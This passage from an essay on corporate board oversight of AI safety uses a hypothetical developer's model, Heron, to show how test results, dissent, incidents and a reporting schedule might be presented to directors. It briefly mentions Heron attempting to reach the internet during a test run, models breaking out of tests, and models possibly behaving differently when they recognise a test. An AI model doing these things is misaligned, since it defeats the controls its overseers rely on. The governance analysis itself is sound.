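| Dissent | Two of the panel's seven members would wait for the Portuguese tests. The lead evaluator agrees with them, because the previous model's filters were weaker outside English. |
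| Incidents | On 3 March Heron tried to reach the internet in one of 40 cybersecurity test runs. The network controls blocked it. Staff do not yet know why it tried. |
| Ending the trial | Alder's head of security can cut off Marlow's access at any hour without asking anyone. |

A second table compares the results with limits that staff set before testing began. The likely range is a 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in a limited number of attempts.

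| Test | Limit | Result | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers get past the filters, English | 2 percent of attempts | 1.5 percent (9 of 600) | 0.8 to 2.8 percent |
| Attackers get past the filters, Portuguese | 2 percent of attempts | Not tested | Unknown |
| Correct answers about making a pathogen | 60 percent | 52 percent (104 of 200) | 45 to 59 percent |

A one-line summary that Heron had passed every test it took would be true, but the paper shows that it would mean little. Nobody has tested the filters in the language of 8,000 users, and the true rate at which attacks succeed in English could be as high as 2.8 percent. If attackers kept succeeding 1.5 percent of the time, staff would need about 3,000 attempts, five times as many as they have made, to show with the same confidence that the rate was below the limit.

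The whole range for the pathogen result is below the limit, but the result comes from an older checkpoint. The range also accounts only for chance variation, not for the possibility that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test or that attackers are cleverer than Alder's.

With this paper, the directors could reasonably approve the trial for the English-speaking users with web search alone. They would accept some doubt about the filters because the trial is small and Alder can end it quickly. The other 8,000 users would wait for the Portuguese tests. A director who saw only the request for approval would have no reason to separate the two groups.

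The features row would prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Toner found over GPT-4, since nobody could mistake one unconditional approval for three. Alder's head of safety would write the paper. The lead evaluator would sign a statement that it included every relevant test, and the panel's secretary would copy the approvals from the minutes. The chief executive could add his recommendation on a separate page but could not change what the others had written.

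Some real developers would struggle to fill in the column of limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If the column is empty, the board should ask management to set a limit before anyone runs the next test.

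Most of the developers also scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The incidents row helps a little, because staff can use it to report odd behaviour that doesn't fit any of the planned tests.

### A schedule with named carriers

A board paper is useful only when directors have a decision to make. They also need regular information between decisions and a quick warning when something goes wrong. The schedule below covers all three and includes the reporting rules suggested in earlier sections. The intervals are suggestions, except that California and Illinois law requires developers to share staff disclosures at least quarterly.

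| Type | Report | Carrier | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Models in training and internal use, results near a limit, changes to tests, decisions to continue after an alert | Head of safety | Monthly |
| Routine | Main risks across the company and overdue repairs | Chief risk officer | Quarterly |
| Routine | Staff disclosures and the company's responses | Outside firm that runs the channel | Quarterly |
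| Routine | A sample of board papers checked against the original test records | Head of internal audit | Twice a year |
| Pre-decision | Board paper on a release, a major internal deployment or a large training run | Head of safety, with the lead evaluator's signature | Five working days before the decision |
| Pre-decision | Written advice on required approvals and the partner's contract | General counsel | With the board paper |
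| Pre-decision | Full findings, and any access the company refused | Outside assessor | Same day management receives them |
| Urgent | A model breaks out of a test or enters someone else's system | Head of security | Within 24 hours and before any restart |
| Urgent | A partner tests a model without approval | General counsel | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Urgent | The review panel is divided, or management rejects its advice | Chair of the panel | Next working day |

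Urgent reports would go to the chair of the board safety committee, who would decide whether to call the other members. Each carrier needs a deputy to cover holidays and illness. If a report concerns the carrier's own conduct, the head of internal audit should send it instead.

Urgent reports can be short and incomplete, because someone who waits until every fact is certain will report too late. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack needed correcting within days, so the chair could expect a second version of any urgent report.

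### Objections to fuller reporting

The schedule produces 22 routine reports a year. If each took two pages, directors would have to read 44 pages in addition to the papers for decisions. That is manageable for a committee whose main job is safety, but it would be much harder for an audit committee that also oversees a large company's accounts.

Adding sources of assurance can leave a board worse informed. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue", which occurs when risk officers, auditors and outside experts all report separately, repeat one another and leave some subjects uncovered. He recommends that they coordinate their work, use the same terms and combine reports where appropriate. However, whoever writes the combined report can understate disagreements. Each contributor should therefore approve the summary of their own findings, and the combined report should include the originals.

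Many directors lack the expertise to judge a test of a dangerous capability, but few of the questions in the Alder example require it. A banker or a lawyer can ask why staff skipped the Portuguese tests, or why two panel members wanted to wait. The committee needs at least one member like Kolter or Christiano, or an analyst of its own, for harder questions, such as whether a 200-question test about pathogens measures anything useful. The other directors may defer to an expert member and stop asking questions, so the chair could ask the least technical member to speak first.

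Confidentiality matters because a paper that explained how attackers defeated the filters, or which steps in making a pathogen the model got right, would be valuable to a thief. Directors seldom need such details. The Alder paper contains success rates and sample sizes but no methods. A director who needs more could read the full record at the company's offices, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive material that only some auditors should see. Directors with ties to a partner or a competitor may have to leave the room for some items. Managers should not use the danger of leaks as a reason to withhold the result itself, since knowing that the filters failed in 3 percent of attempts would help an attacker very little.

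Reporting to the board can also delay a release. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, and that correcting them could have taken weeks or months. He argues that haste is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example only weakly supports his argument, since nothing suggests that a report to the board on severe risks would have caught those mistakes.

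Most of the delay comes from doing the missing work, not from reporting it. Alder's staff could send the paper five working days ahead while finishing other launch preparations. The Portuguese tests would take another two weeks, but Alder would need them to protect those users even if it had no board. If a real emergency requires a faster decision, such as releasing a fix for a dangerous fault, the chair could approve it by telephone and the full committee could review it afterwards.

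Finally, directors who receive this much information may start to run the safety programme themselves. If they choose the tests, redesign the filters and approve every checkpoint, they will be judging their own work, as the executives and technical leaders on OpenAI's first safety committee did. Managers may also stop taking responsibility for decisions they expect the board to change. The committee can avoid most of this by deciding whether Alder has met its conditions and leaving management to fix any problems. For example, it could refuse to approve the Portuguese trial until attackers succeed in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, but it shouldn't tell the engineers how to achieve that.
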